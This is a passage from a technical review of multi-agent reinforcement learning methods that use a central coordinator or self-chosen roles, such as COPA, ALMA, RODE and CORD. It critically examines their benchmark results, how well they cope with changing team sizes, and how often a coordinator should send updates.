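where sᵢ is the part of the state that belongs to subtask i, and **a**ᵢ contains the actions of the agents assigned to it. This only has to hold in the situations that a well-trained team gets into. A firefighter could wander over to someone else's building, but a good one wouldn't. The designer also has to specify the subtasks in advance, along with the objects that belong to each and a separate reward for each.

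Iqbal and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They trained the agents against enemy armies that started as far apart as possible, then moved the armies closer together. ALMA's performance held steady and rose slightly at medium distances, where units could more easily switch from fighting one army to fighting another. It fell once the armies were so close that units fighting one army came under attack from another or bumped into teammates. Warehouse jobs in distant aisles would probably be independent enough for ALMA, but jobs that share a narrow aisle would not, because a robot on one job could block a robot on the other without seeing it.

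ALMA beat COPA in most of these tests, although Iqbal and colleagues gave COPA the same communication frequency and labels showing which subtask each object belonged to. In SaveTheCity, COPA didn't learn a reasonable policy within the training time. The tasks favour ALMA because they consist of separable parts, a structure built into ALMA. Still, the results suggest that when a designer knows how the work divides, explicit jobs are easier to learn than vectors whose meaning has to develop during training.

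Later work varies what the coordinator takes into account. In *CORD*, Matsuyama, Su and colleagues (2025) criticise COPA for ignoring how agents affect one another. Their high-level controller chooses each agent's role using all agents' current observations and the others' previous actions and roles. Its training objective rewards roles that depend on what teammates are doing and that differ from one another. In their example of a construction team, hard rock slows the excavators, so some transporters switch to clearing debris. The controller needs every agent's observation whenever it assigns roles, so CORD, like COPA, needs a link to the team.

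A coordinator doesn't always need a trained policy of its own. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025) train decentralised agents to carry out tasks described as automata, which are diagrams of the stages a task goes through. They show that the value functions learned in training can also be used to assign the tasks optimally at test time. A coordinator can then compare the predicted values of different assignments.

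### Roles that agents work out for themselves

Agents can also have changing roles without a coordinator. In *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), each agent computes a role from its current observation at every step, and the role sets the parameters of its policy. The agent's history is used only during training, when an added loss penalises roles that are hard to predict from its past behaviour. This keeps roles from changing erratically between steps. COPA has a similar objective, partly inspired by ROMA, that links a strategy to the behaviour that follows it. ROMA discards its central parts after training, so it is still a CTDE method.

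In one StarCraft battle, ten ROMA units faced eleven enemies. The units' roles first depended on their positions, which helped them form an arc around the enemy. A few steps later, the roles depended on health, and the healthiest units moved forward to draw fire while the others shot from behind. The units needed no instruction to switch roles, because their observations contained the relevant information.

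In *RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), agents choose roles periodically. Early in training, the algorithm groups actions by their effects, and each group, such as attacks or moves away from the enemy, becomes a role. All agents share one role selector, but each runs it on its own local history, usually every five steps. Until the next choice, the agent can take only the actions in its role. Roles can therefore last several steps, as they do in COPA, but the agents need no message from outside.

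RODE also shows that a team without a coordinator can sometimes cope with a change in size. Wang and colleagues trained six units to fight 24 enemies, then moved the learned policies to larger battles. After relearning only what the new actions did, the team won half its games with three times as many units. But periodic role choice was probably not the main reason for RODE's strong results. When the researchers kept the two-level structure but removed the learned action representations and let every role use all actions, performance fell to about the level of QMIX.

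Agents with local roles can't check that their choices fit together. Wang and colleagues point out that RODE's agents choose at the same time and may all decide to attack the same type of enemy. They train the selector on the team's reward to make this less likely, but no agent sees the others' choices before making its own. *R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with two drones and two fires. If the drones have similar observations at the start, they tend to adopt the same role and fly to the same fire.

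Goel and colleagues respond by rewarding roles that lead to distinct future behaviour, which raised win rates by up to 20% on StarCraft benchmarks. The reward makes the roles more different, but each drone still derives its role from its own history. Two drones with identical histories have the same probability of choosing each role, so they can both pick the same fire. A coach that sees both drones can prevent this by sending them different vectors.

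Some methods assign roles only during training. In *Learning to Transfer Role Assignment Across Team Sizes*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) put the assignment inside the mixing network, where it determines how much each agent's score counts towards each role. They train this network on a small team and reuse it to train a larger one. Once training ends, each agent acts on its own observations, and no component assigns roles.

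### The design space of mixed execution

Lee and colleagues give a general description of systems like COPA, which they call "centralised training with mixed execution". A designer of such a system has four main choices to make:

- **What the coordinator sees.** It needs team-level information that no single agent could put together from its own observations. This can be incomplete, such as a delayed or compressed summary of the robots' reports.
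- **What it sends.** The signal can be a role, a subgoal, a skill or a learned vector. At the extreme, it can be a basic action such as "turn left".
- **How often it sends.** It can send a signal once at the start, at fixed intervals, when some event triggers it, or at every step.
- **How much authority it has.** Agents may be free to override a signal, or they may have to follow it.

The coordinator can also send every agent the same signal. With three possible signals and six robots, it then has only 3 options to compare, instead of the 3⁶ = 729 it would have if it chose a signal for each robot separately. The drawback is that a common signal gives identical agents no basis for acting differently from one another.

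Lee and colleagues recommend letting agents override the coordinator in volatile or safety-critical settings, such as when it sends congestion alerts to vehicles. They compare this arrangement to a correlated equilibrium. For tightly coupled teams they prefer binding assignments, such as sending a warehouse robot on a longer route to keep an aisle clear. They compare these to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a player has to commit before it sees its recommendation.

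An agent may have a good reason to refuse an assignment, because it may have information that the coordinator lacks. For example, a robot may detect a fallen box that is missing from the coordinator's data. But the other assignments assume that this robot will do its part, so if it abandons the north aisle, that aisle may go unserved until the next signal.

The systems above make these choices differently:

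| System | Information behind the role | What the role is | When it can change | How it binds the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Global state | A learned vector | Every T steps, by default 4 | The agent's network can learn to give it more or less weight |
| ALMA | Global state | A subtask | Every 5 or 3 steps | The agent sees only that subtask and acts on its values for it |
| RODE | The agent's local history | A set of permitted actions | Usually every 5 steps | The agent can't take other actions until it chooses again |
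| ROMA | The agent's current observation | A learned vector that sets the policy | Every step | The agent acts on the policy that the role produces |

Only COPA and ALMA have a coordinator during execution. Lee and colleagues call this kind of intermittent coordination "underexplored", which is fair in that researchers have done little to compare these choices systematically. But COPA already combined a globally informed coach with periodic signals in 2021. Industry uses this combination too. Under VDA 5050, an interface standard for mobile robots, a central fleet controller assigns orders and routes, while each robot handles its own local movement.

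Designers must also decide how to train the two levels. Lee and colleagues suggest first teaching the agents a range of distinguishable behaviours, then freezing the agents while the coordinator learns which behaviours to request. This makes the coordinator's task easier because the agents' responses to its signals no longer change. The two levels can also be trained together, and ALMA provides some evidence for doing so. Iqbal and colleagues got their best results this way, although agents trained under a simple allocation rule also became about four times as effective, without further training, when combined with ALMA's allocation policy.

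### Where CTDE and centralised execution fit

Lee and colleagues write k for the coordination period. Every k steps the coordinator chooses new signals **z** from the state s, and between those steps each agent keeps its latest signal. The team's policy is

π(**a** | **h**, **z**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁, z₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ, zₙ).

As k grows without limit, the coordinator sends signals only at the start. The agents then act as in CTDE, except that each begins with an assigned role. To recover CTDE exactly, the designer must also remove that first signal or make it uninformative. Each factor then depends only on the agent's own history, as in the Dec-POMDP policy.

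At the other end, when k = 1, the coordinator sends every agent a new signal at every step. This still differs from centralised execution because the policy has a separate factor for each agent, and each agent chooses its own action using its local history. A robot told to serve the north aisle can still stop for an obstacle that only it has seen. With three roles, the coordinator chooses among 729 combinations of roles for six robots, whereas a central controller chooses among 15,625 combinations of actions.

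The two arrangements are the same only if the coordinator sends a signal at every step and each signal specifies a basic action. COPA's vectors are continuous and could in principle encode individual actions, so if the coach sent one at every step, training might produce a coach that dictates every move. This is harder if the coach waits several steps between vectors, because each vector would have to encode moves that depend on observations the players have not yet made.

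## Whether a coordinator helps a team cope with new members

The main claim for COPA is that a team with a coach can train on some team compositions and then do well with others without further training, which is called zero-shot generalisation. This would let an operator add a seventh robot to a warehouse team without retraining the whole team.

A new team may have more or fewer members than any team in training, or a familiar number of members with unfamiliar skills, such as one robot that is faster than the rest. Its membership may also change in the middle of a job. A policy that copes with one of these changes can fail at another. For example, seven robots may work well together from the start of a shift but take far too long to notice that one has broken down.

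If a coached team beats an uncoached one on a new composition, that doesn't quite prove that the coach helps the team cope with new members, because the coach might help a familiar team just as much.

### COPA's resource-collection test

In the main test, agents gather resources on a square map 1.8 units wide and carry them home one at a time. The map always holds six resources, two each of red, green and blue. Every agent has a top speed and a separate skill for each colour. Collecting a resource earns ten times the agent's skill at that colour, so an agent with a skill of 0.9 earns 9 and one with a skill of 0.1 earns 1. Bringing the resource home earns 1 more. Occasionally an invader heads for the home, and the team gains 4 for catching it or loses 4 if it gets through. Each agent sees only what is within 0.2 units of it, at most about 4% of the map.

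Liu and colleagues trained teams of two to four agents, then tested them with five agents, with six, and with a number that varied between two and six. In the varying test, an agent joined or left every 8 to 12 steps, or about 14 times in a 145-step episode. All three tests also changed the agents' skills and speeds, which took only three values each in training but could fall anywhere within a range in testing. The tests therefore don't separate the effect of team size from the effect of these other changes. Each test used 1,000 random scenarios and five separately trained copies of each learned method.

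COPA builds on A-QMIX, a version of QMIX with attention layers that can handle a changing number of agents, so A-QMIX is the natural baseline. The table shows average rewards and their spread across trained copies.

| Team | What the agents act on | 5 agents | 6 agents | Varying number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-QMIX | Their own narrow view | 96.9 ± 2.1 | 115.1 ± 2.1 | 66.2 ± 1.6 |
| A-QMIX, periodic global view | The same, plus the whole map every fourth step | 93.1 ± 20.4 | 104.2 ± 22.6 | 68.9 ± 12.6 |
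| Hand-written greedy rule | A fixed rule | 115.3 | 142.4 | 71.6 |
| A-QMIX, full view | The whole map at every step | 157.4 ± 8.5 | 179.6 ± 9.8 | 114.3 ± 6.2 |
| COPA | Their own narrow view, plus a vector from the coach every fourth step | 175.6 ± 1.9 | 203.2 ± 2.5 | 124.9 ± 0.9 |

COPA beats plain A-QMIX by 81% with five agents, 77% with six and 89% with a varying number. A-QMIX does worse than even the greedy rule, which sends each agent to the resource it is best at collecting and sends the nearest agent after an invader. The comparison is slightly unfair because the rule requires knowing where the resources are and which agent is nearest to the invader, and an agent with such a narrow view usually can't know either.

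### What produced the gain

With five agents, COPA scores 78.7 more than A-QMIX. Agents that have no coach but see the whole map at every step score 60.5 more than A-QMIX, about three quarters of COPA's gain. The extra information alone could therefore account for most of the gain, as one would expect in a game where an agent with a narrow view must spend much of its time searching.

However, COPA's coach looks at the map only every fourth step, and agents that look at the map themselves every fourth step do no better on average than agents that never see it. Their results vary widely, with a spread of 20.4, about ten times that of plain A-QMIX. The occasional view may have helped some copies and harmed others.

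The coach and these agents see the same map at the same times, so the difference must come from what happens to the information afterwards. A COPA player has its vector as an input at all four steps, whereas an A-QMIX agent's view shrinks to almost nothing after one step, so it has to store whatever it needs in memory. A useful control would be an A-QMIX agent that keeps the latest map as an input until the next one arrives, but this is missing. If that agent matched COPA, it would show that the coach helps mainly by keeping information available.

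The test also can't show that the coach has to be a separate component, since each player could receive the map every fourth step and compute its own vector with a copy of the coach's network.

COPA's remaining lead over the agents with a full view, 18.2 points with five agents, seems to depend on how it was trained. Without the objective that makes strategies recognisable from behaviour, COPA only matched those agents in training, and none of the baselines had a comparable objective. Liu and colleagues suggest that the coach helps most when it makes agents behave consistently over time, because a coordination period of four steps worked better than one of two, even though the shorter period gives agents fresher information. This is indirect evidence, since they don't report measuring how consistently the agents behaved.

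Matsuyama and colleagues later tested their own role-assigning system, CORD, on the same task with the same training sizes, and included a control with random roles. With five agents, the team scored 118.4 when the controller assigned roles at random and 176.1 when it learned to assign them from the team's reward. CORD's extra rewards for well-chosen and varied roles raised this to 183.4. Agents therefore need roles that suit the situation, not just any roles. The gap between random and learned roles may overstate the value of good roles, though, because random ones can mislead the agents.

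The 176.1 is also almost identical to COPA's 175.6. The CORD agents trained for twice as long, so this isn't an exact replication, but the similar score makes it less likely that COPA's result depends on some detail of its design.

I read these results as good evidence that a coach helps agents that can see very little, and that this help carries over to somewhat larger teams. They don't show that the coach is especially good for *new* teams. COPA was already well ahead of A-QMIX during training, with two to four agents. Its lead is largest when membership varies during the episode, but only slightly, and many of the teams in that test have sizes seen in training. Liu and colleagues also don't report how well COPA does when it trains on five agents, so we can't tell how much performance drops because that size is new.

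### The StarCraft battles

The StarCraft results support a similar conclusion. Liu and colleagues took two existing sets of battles between teams of three to eight units and made them harder by scattering the units in two to four groups and cutting their sight range to 3. The baseline was REFIL, which extends A-QMIX by also learning from imagined splits of the team into two groups. COPA learned from these imagined splits too.

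| Battles | REFIL | REFIL, periodic global view | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unit types | 12.9% ± 3.4 | 22.1% ± 8.0 | 26.1% ± 3.0 |
| Three unit types | 5.8% ± 0.2 | 8.5% ± 1.0 | 11.6% ± 1.2 |

In the battles, COPA won about twice as often as REFIL. But periodic global views also helped agents without a coach, unlike in resource collection. These views account for about 70% of COPA's gain in battles with two unit types and just under half in battles with three. With two unit types, the ranges for COPA and for REFIL with periodic views overlap, and each average comes from only three trained copies. The evidence that a coach helps more than periodic information is therefore weak with two unit types and a little stronger with three.

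The training battles included teams of three to eight units, so these win rates don't measure how well a team copes with unfamiliar sizes. Even with a coach, the team won only about one in four battles with two unit types and one in nine with three.

### When seeing more makes agents worse

Extra information can hurt trained agents, though it can't hurt an ideal planner. COPA's rescue game is the clearest example. Robots with different skills put out fires on a 10 × 10 grid of buildings. Each fire has an emergency level between 0 and 1, and the team's reward is the fall in the sum of the squared levels. A robot with a skill of 0.5 earns 0.9² − 0.4² = 0.65 by working on a fire at level 0.9, but only 0.25 by putting out one at level 0.5. The team gets more reward by sending robots to the worst fires, and a wider view should help the robots find them.

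Liu and colleagues found that teams of robots scored lower when each robot could see more of the grid. They trained teams of three to five robots and tested them on 500 new games with teams of two to eight. A-QMIX and REFIL both scored lower when the robots saw the whole grid than when they saw part of it. COPA beat both methods with either view, but its score also fell as the researchers widened each robot's own view from 1 square to 5, which amounts to the whole grid.

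Liu and colleagues conjecture that the full view makes learning more complicated. This could happen in two ways. The robots may learn more slowly when they have more to look at, in which case they would also do badly with familiar teams. Or they may learn habits that suit the training teams but fail with others. Readers can't tell from test scores alone which explanation applies.

MIPI, a 2023 method, is based on the second explanation. In *Mutual-Information Regularized Multi-Agent Policy Iteration*, Wang, Ye and Lu argue that an agent which relies heavily on information about its team will make mistakes when that information takes values it has never seen. In their example, two agents, each of type A or B, each choose 0 or 1. The team's rewards are as follows.

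| Types of agents 1 and 2 | Both choose 0 | Only agent 2 chooses 1 | Only agent 1 chooses 1 | Both choose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (training) | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B and A (training) | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B and B (test) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In training, the pair can learn a separate plan for each line-up and earn 10 every time. If it then repeats either plan in the new team, it earns 0, because each agent has learned to base its choice on its partner. Two agents that always choose 0 earn 8 in every team. A rule that uses only an agent's own type, with A choosing 0 and B choosing 1, would earn 10 in all three teams.

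MIPI therefore penalises agents during training for letting their choices depend on information about anything other than themselves. In StarCraft battles with three unit types, it won 54.8% of the time with the three to five units it had trained on and 46.7% with eight. REFIL won 60.5% with the training team sizes but only 22.4% with eight units. MIPI's benefit was smaller on the other two sets of battles, though it still had the best score in eight of nine tests on larger teams.

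Agents can also perform worse if their sight range increases after training. Shao, Lou and colleagues trained StarCraft units with a sight range of 3 and then let them see further (*Self-Organized Group for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Win rates dropped sharply for three rival methods but not for their own, SOG. An operator who upgrades a trained robot's sensors should probably expect to retrain it.

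The form of the information also matters. *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams* (Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara, 2019) tested teams of six agents that had to spread out over six landmarks. Under five standard methods, the agents knew the position and velocity of every teammate but never succeeded. Agents that could not see their teammates but exchanged messages with them succeeded in 93% of episodes. The two groups differed in architecture as much as in information, because the standard methods received everything as one long list of numbers, while the messaging agents used attention to pick out what was relevant.

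A coach may help for a similar reason, since its vector is a short summary and the player doesn't have to learn which of 15 other objects to ignore. But the coach sees the whole state, and an unfamiliar team is as new to it as to the players. These experiments don't explain why the coach handles the full view better than the players do.

### Later comparisons

The most direct later test of coordinators on changing teams is the 2025 evaluation of CORD. Matsuyama and colleagues trained CORD, COPA, REFIL and several other methods on StarCraft battles with three to seven units, then tested them with two units and with eight. The table compares the win rates of COPA and CORD with those of REFIL, which has no coordinator.

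| Battles | Units | REFIL | COPA | CORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit type | 2 | 56.4% | 57.0% | 59.3% |
| One unit type | 8 | 65.6% | 48.8% | 65.5% |
| Two unit types (sz) | 2 | 59.4% | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| Two unit types (sz) | 8 | 43.4% | 37.0% | 49.1% |
| Three unit types (csz) | 2 | 52.0% | 58.3% | 54.3% |
| Three unit types (csz) | 8 | 57.2% | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| Three unit types (MMM) | 2 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 28.8% |
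| Three unit types (MMM) | 8 | 59.6% | 61.2% | 71.3% |
| Average | | 52.4% | 50.8% | 57.1% |

COPA did no better than REFIL on average, and with eight units it did worse in three of four cases. Its results varied widely between training runs, with spreads of 21 and 32 percentage points in two of the eight-unit tests. CORD beat REFIL by about 5 points on average. A good coordinator still helped, but far less than COPA's coach had in resource collection.

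How much the units could see is a likely reason for the difference. Matsuyama and colleagues describe REFIL and A-QMIX as CTDE methods "with full observation". If they mean full observation during execution, a coordinator had no missing information to supply and could only add direction. They blame the CTDE methods' decline on a failure to use global information. That explanation would be odd if the agents already had the information, unless they hadn't learned to use it.

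The same evaluation includes a harder case, in which new teammates follow their own policies. In resource collection, the trained method controlled only some of the five agents, and built-in policies controlled the rest. CORD scored 139.2, COPA 130.0 and A-QMIX 115.7. In a navigation task where four agents had to cover four landmarks, REFIL's score fell from −129 in training to −350 with unfamiliar partners, while CORD's fell only from −109 to −114.

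But a coordinator can also come to rely on the agents it trained with. When Matsuyama and colleagues removed CORD's extra rewards, its controller scored 93.0 with unfamiliar partners, below the 110.0 achieved with random roles. The same controller had done far better than random roles when it had trained with every agent on the team. Presumably it had learned assignments that work only if every agent carries out its part. This is a serious limitation for an operator who mixes robots from different suppliers.

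The ranking of methods can also change with the set-up. Shao and colleagues found that SOG, in which temporary leaders pool information from nearby agents, beat COPA in resource collection. They trained on two to five agents with a sight range of 0.5 or 1.0, and tested on six to eight. In the CORD evaluation, where the sight range was only 0.2, SOG scored 58.6 with unfamiliar partners, less than half of COPA's 130.0. SOG's leaders can recruit only agents they can see, so they probably found hardly any to lead, whereas COPA's coach can reach every agent.

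Each of these papers also finds that its own method is the best overall, which is normal in the field but a reason for caution. Comparisons between two rival methods are often more informative because the researchers have no stake in which one wins, though the test setup still needs checking. For example, ALMA does badly in most of the CORD tests, but the researchers had set its number of subtasks to one, which left its coordinator with nothing to divide up.

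Decentralised methods have meanwhile improved. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes HOLA, a method that trains drones and four-legged robots to chase faster targets by practising with a growing range of partners. In one test with two unfamiliar partners in each team of three, HOLA succeeded in 82% of games and MAPPO in no more than 40%. A coach that doubled MAPPO's success rate would therefore only have matched HOLA, which relies on better training and uses no coach.

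HOLA also did well when robots joined or left during the chase. Drones caught about 73% of their targets in familiar layouts and 85% in new ones, where extra obstacles made it easier to corner them. The four-legged robots caught 57% and 63%, 6 to 10 points more than with MAPPO. HOLA has no coach, but when Li and colleagues moved to physical robots, they used motion-capture cameras to track every robot and a central planner to run the policies and radio out commands. Those robots therefore still depended on a central system and a working link. *PC3D* (Akman and Kucharski, 2026) reports gains on unfamiliar team sizes for agents that act only on their local histories. Neither paper compares its method with a coach.

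Liu and colleagues tested COPA only with a coach and link that always worked, and the coach received a complete, current and correct state each time it sent a signal. An incorrect state is an ordinary risk when a team gains members. If nobody adds the seventh robot to the coach's list, the coach will plan for six, and the newcomer will start work without a strategy.

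## How often the coordinator must update the team

A coordinator sends signals only every few steps, and the situation can change in between, so the team can be left with the wrong instructions even when the coordinator has complete and correct information. An assignment is stale when an agent still follows it after the situation that justified it has changed.

Suppose the warehouse coordinator sends roles every 10 steps, starting at step 0, and the operator switches packing stations at step 25. The robots last received roles at step 20, so they keep heading for the closed station until new roles arrive at step 30. They therefore spend five steps, 25 to 29, acting on stale roles. A switch at step 21 would have caused nine stale steps, and a switch at step 30 would have caused none. If a change is equally likely at any step in the cycle, a coordination period of k steps leads to an average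 of (k − 1)/2 stale steps per change, or 4.5 here.

A delay in the coordinator's information can keep the robots in the wrong roles for a whole extra update period. If the information is three steps old, the signal at step 30 reflects the warehouse at step 27, after the switch, and is still right. If it is six steps old, the signal reflects step 24, before the switch, and the robots keep the wrong roles until the next signal at step 40.

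### A lane game with hidden changes

Lee and colleagues study this in a repeated version of their lane game. Four agents play for 200 steps with a collision penalty of 1. A hidden rule determines which agent belongs in which lane, and it changes every 25 steps. Only the coordinator can see the rule, and every k steps it sends each agent its current lane. (In the one-shot game, any arrangement without collisions earned the full reward, so an old assignment could never have gone bad.)

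If the coordinator sends signals at least every 25 steps, it responds to every change. With a longer period k, it misses some. At k = 50, it sends signals at steps 0, 50, 100 and 150, so the agents never receive the assignments that begin at steps 25, 75, 125 and 175. Lee and colleagues report that recovery takes time of order k, regardless of the time between changes. The agents don't have to relearn anything and only wait for the next signal.

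For a given k, though, recovery time also depends on how the two schedules line up. Signals come at multiples of k and changes at multiples of 25, so if k divides 25, a signal coincides with every change, which may shorten recovery. The table gives the number of stale steps in a 200-step game, assuming the coordinator reads the state just after each change. The last column shows the average if the signals start at a random point in the cycle and the agents begin with the right lanes.

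| Period k | Stale steps, signals at multiples of k | Stale steps, random starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 31.5 |
| 20 | 60 | 66.5 |
| 24 | 140 | 80.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 84 |
| 26 | 28 | 87.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 129.5 |

With a period of 25, the team spends no steps on stale assignments, but with a period of 24 it spends 140, even though the coordinator sends one more signal. If the coordinator instead reads the state just before each change, 25 becomes the worst choice, because every signal after the first is out of date when it arrives, and the team spends 175 of the 200 steps on stale assignments. A good score at k = 5 or k = 25 in this game may therefore be weak evidence that those periods work well elsewhere. Changing the state at random times would make the test fairer.

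Lee and colleagues also removed the coordinator and let the agents continue with the last signal they received. In the example they give, the team scored 670 with the coordinator and 432 without it, about 36% less. The relative loss was smaller with longer periods between signals, and they take this as a sign that such teams rely less on the coordinator. That is true, but a coordinator that rarely sends signals also contributes less when it is present, so removing it lowers the score less.

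The game illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about real teams, because its designers gave the coordinator the right answer and gave the agents no way to discover it. Lee and colleagues conclude only that the designer should consider the speed of change when choosing the update period, and they don't recommend a particular one.

A rough calculation shows how. Suppose a round of signals costs m, each stale step costs ℓ, and changes come about every τ steps at unpredictable times. As long as k is no longer than τ, the cost per step is roughly

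m/k + ℓ(k − 1)/(2τ),

which is lowest at k = √(2τm/ℓ). With τ = 25, m = 2 and ℓ = 4, the best period is 5 steps. If changes become four times rarer, it only doubles, to 10.

### Why COPA did best with a period of four

Liu and colleagues trained separate COPA teams in the resource-collection task with periods of 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps between updates. There was no penalty for sending messages, and the teams with a period of 4 did best. They attribute this to the players behaving more consistently. The result doesn't fit the reasoning above, which implies that a coordinator should send signals at every step when there is no penalty for sending them.

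But the period also affects how the coach learns. With a period of two, COPA's decoder must recover each strategy from only two actions. The coach also draws each vector at random, so a short period exposes the players to more random changes even when nothing has happened. Either effect could lower performance at a period of two even if fresh signals are not harmful in themselves. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one team and then vary the period only during execution.

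RODE shows a similar pattern, although it has no coordinator. Wang and colleagues varied the time between role choices on four StarCraft maps and found that 5 or 7 steps usually worked well. They attribute this to a complicated interaction between the interval and exploration, optimisation and the stability of learning, which suggests that the best interval depends partly on training.

Frequent updates look better when a controller only has to recompute its own plan and has no team to coordinate. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller for pushing a block succeeded in an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, 16.8 when it replanned every four steps, and 12.9 when it replanned every six.

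With a fleet, the benefit of frequent updates is less reliable. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (2026) reports that more frequent central replanning raised the throughput of simulated fleets on two crowded maps, one of them a warehouse, but did not help consistently on a third map or with fewer robots. Before each update, the planner has to predict where every robot will be when the new plan starts. These predictions are never exact, and the timing errors can build up when replanning is frequent.

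Designers can also make plans that need fewer updates. *Robust Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Delays* (2023) tested plans that leave enough room for robots to run a few steps late. In one set of simulations, allowing for three steps of delay cut the average number of replans from 19 to 0.18 but raised the time to finish all the tasks from 265 to 279 steps. A loose assignment such as "serve the north aisle" may also need fewer updates than an exact route.

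### Sending a strategy only when it has changed

COPA's coach doesn't have to send every vector it computes. Liu and colleagues add a rule with a threshold β. Every T steps, the coach computes a new vector for each agent and measures its distance from the one the agent already has:

‖z_new − z_old‖ = √(sum of the squared differences).

The coach sends an agent a new vector only if its distance from the vector the agent already holds is at least a threshold β. If an agent holds (1, 2) and the coach now computes (3, 3), the distance is √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.24, so the coach sends the update when β is 2 but not when β is 3. Designers can change β after training, so one trained model can work at many message rates.

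The table shows how the rule affected rewards in resource collection. Full communication (100%) would mean sending a message to every agent at every step.

| Threshold β | Share of full communication | Reward, 5 agents | Reward, varying number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 175.6 | 124.9 |
| 2 | 18% | 174.4 | 122.8 |
| 3 | 13% | 168.8 | 120.0 |
| 5 | 8% | 149.3 | 104.7 |
| 8 | 4% | 109.4 | 80.6 |

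Cutting the message rate from 25% to 13% lowers the five-agent team's reward by only 4%. The loss grows to 15% at a message rate of 8% and to 38% at 4%, when each agent receives a message from the coach about once every 25 steps. Even then, the team scores higher than A-QMIX, which has no coach and scores 96.9.

Liu and colleagues also compared three versions of the task that change at different speeds. In the slowest, resources always appear in the same places. In the next, resources appear at random and there are no invaders. The fastest has invaders and a changing team. As messages became rarer, rewards fell sooner in the faster versions. Changes in team membership were probably not the main reason, because the five-agent team and the team of varying size lost almost the same share of their reward at every threshold.

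In the StarCraft battles with two unit types, COPA lost about nine tenths of the coach's benefit at 4% of full communication. It won 26.1% of these battles at the normal message rate and 14.3% at the 4% rate, while REFIL, which has no coach, won 12.9%. These results don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that performance "remains strong" at the 4% rate. At 9% of full communication, COPA still won 22.7%, which preserves about three quarters of the benefit.

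These tests show that many of the coach's messages are unnecessary, but they don't show that the threshold drops the right ones. To show that, Liu and colleagues would have to compare the threshold with a fixed schedule that sends equally few messages to the same test teams, such as one message every eight steps (12.5% of full communication). They trained teams with that schedule but report those results only for training.

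The rule reduces how many messages the coach sends to the agents, but the coach still has to read the global state every T steps and compute every vector before it can decide whether to send anything. Suppose the six warehouse robots work for 200 steps with T = 4, and each sends the coach one report per cycle. They send 300 reports whatever the threshold. The coach sends 300 vectors without the rule and 156 at the 13% rate, so the number of vectors falls by 48%, but total traffic falls by only 24%. A robot that receives nothing also can't tell whether its role is still right or its link has failed, unless the coach sends a regular signal that it is working.

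### How much the threshold rule can cost

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the value a team can lose under this rule:

|V* − Ṽ| ≤ 2(nηβ + κ) / (1 − γ).

Here V* is the best possible expected total of future rewards, with later rewards discounted, and Ṽ is the value for a team that follows the threshold rule. The other symbols are:

- n, the number of agents;
- η, the most that the learned team value Q can change when one agent's vector moves by a distance of 1;
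- β, the threshold;
- κ, the largest gap between the learned Q and the true optimal Q;
- γ, the discount factor.

The proof starts with a single step. If every agent's vector is off by at most β, the value of any joint action is off by at most nηβ. The team may overrate the action it takes and underrate the best action by that much each, so it can lose up to 2nηβ. The learning error κ adds at most 2κ to this loss for the same reason. Dividing the sum by 1 − γ bounds the total loss over all future steps.

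The resulting limit can be very loose. Take n = 5, β = 3 and COPA's actual discount factor of 0.99, with made-up values of η = 0.1 and κ = 1. The limit is

2(5 × 0.1 × 3 + 1) / 0.01 = 500.

COPA's five-agent team earned only 175.6 per episode, and with β = 3 it lost 6.8 of that. A guarantee that the team will lose no more than 500 is therefore of little use here, although the limit uses discounted rewards and so isn't on quite the same scale as the measured figures. Even with κ = 0, η would have to be about 0.002 to bring the limit down to 6.8.

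The theorem's condition may not hold between updates. In the main text, it requires each agent's vector to be within β of the coach's current choice at every step. The rule can't ensure this, because the coach checks only every T steps. If T is 4 and the situation changes at step 25, the coach last checked at step 24 and won't check again until step 28. During steps 25 to 27, the vector the coach would choose could be any distance from the one the agent holds.

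The proof in the appendix needs the condition only at the checks, where the rule meets it. Anything that changes between checks counts towards κ, because κ compares a Q based on the state at the last check with the optimal Q for the current state. The theorem therefore still holds, but κ has to cover the worst possible sudden change. If such a change can leave the learned value of an action wrong by 10, the limit is at least 2 × 10 / 0.01 = 2,000. The measured rewards are much better evidence than this limit that a small threshold does little harm.

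### Letting events decide the timing

COPA's threshold makes its updates event-triggered, meaning that they happen when the system meets a certain condition. *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* (Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés, 2017) surveys such methods for agents that have to agree on a common value. In a simple central version, the controller compares the current state with the state it last acted on. It updates its commands when the difference exceeds a set fraction of the remaining disagreement among the agents, so the allowed difference shrinks as the agents approach agreement. Like COPA's coach, this controller reduces updates but not observation, and it needs perfect information about the state at all times.

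A controller can check its trigger condition continuously, at regular intervals (as COPA does), or at irregular times. Regular checks guarantee a minimum gap between updates. Nowzari and colleagues warn that with continuous checks, a badly designed trigger can require infinitely many updates in a finite time.

Self-triggered control also reduces observation, because the controller uses the information it has at each update to schedule the next one and doesn't monitor the system in between. If the warehouse timetable has the packing stations switching at noon, the coordinator can schedule its next update for noon. But if the operator switches them at 11:40, the robots will follow outdated roles for twenty minutes.

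Agents can also start an update. Lee and colleagues distinguish triggers based on the global state, which the coordinator checks, from triggers based on an agent's local history. With a local trigger, a robot that finds an aisle blocked can immediately request a new role without central monitoring. However, it can't react to changes it doesn't observe, which are the ones that most require a coordinator. Lee and colleagues suggest learning a trigger that fires when the team deviates from what the coordinator expected, though they note that event triggers complicate training.

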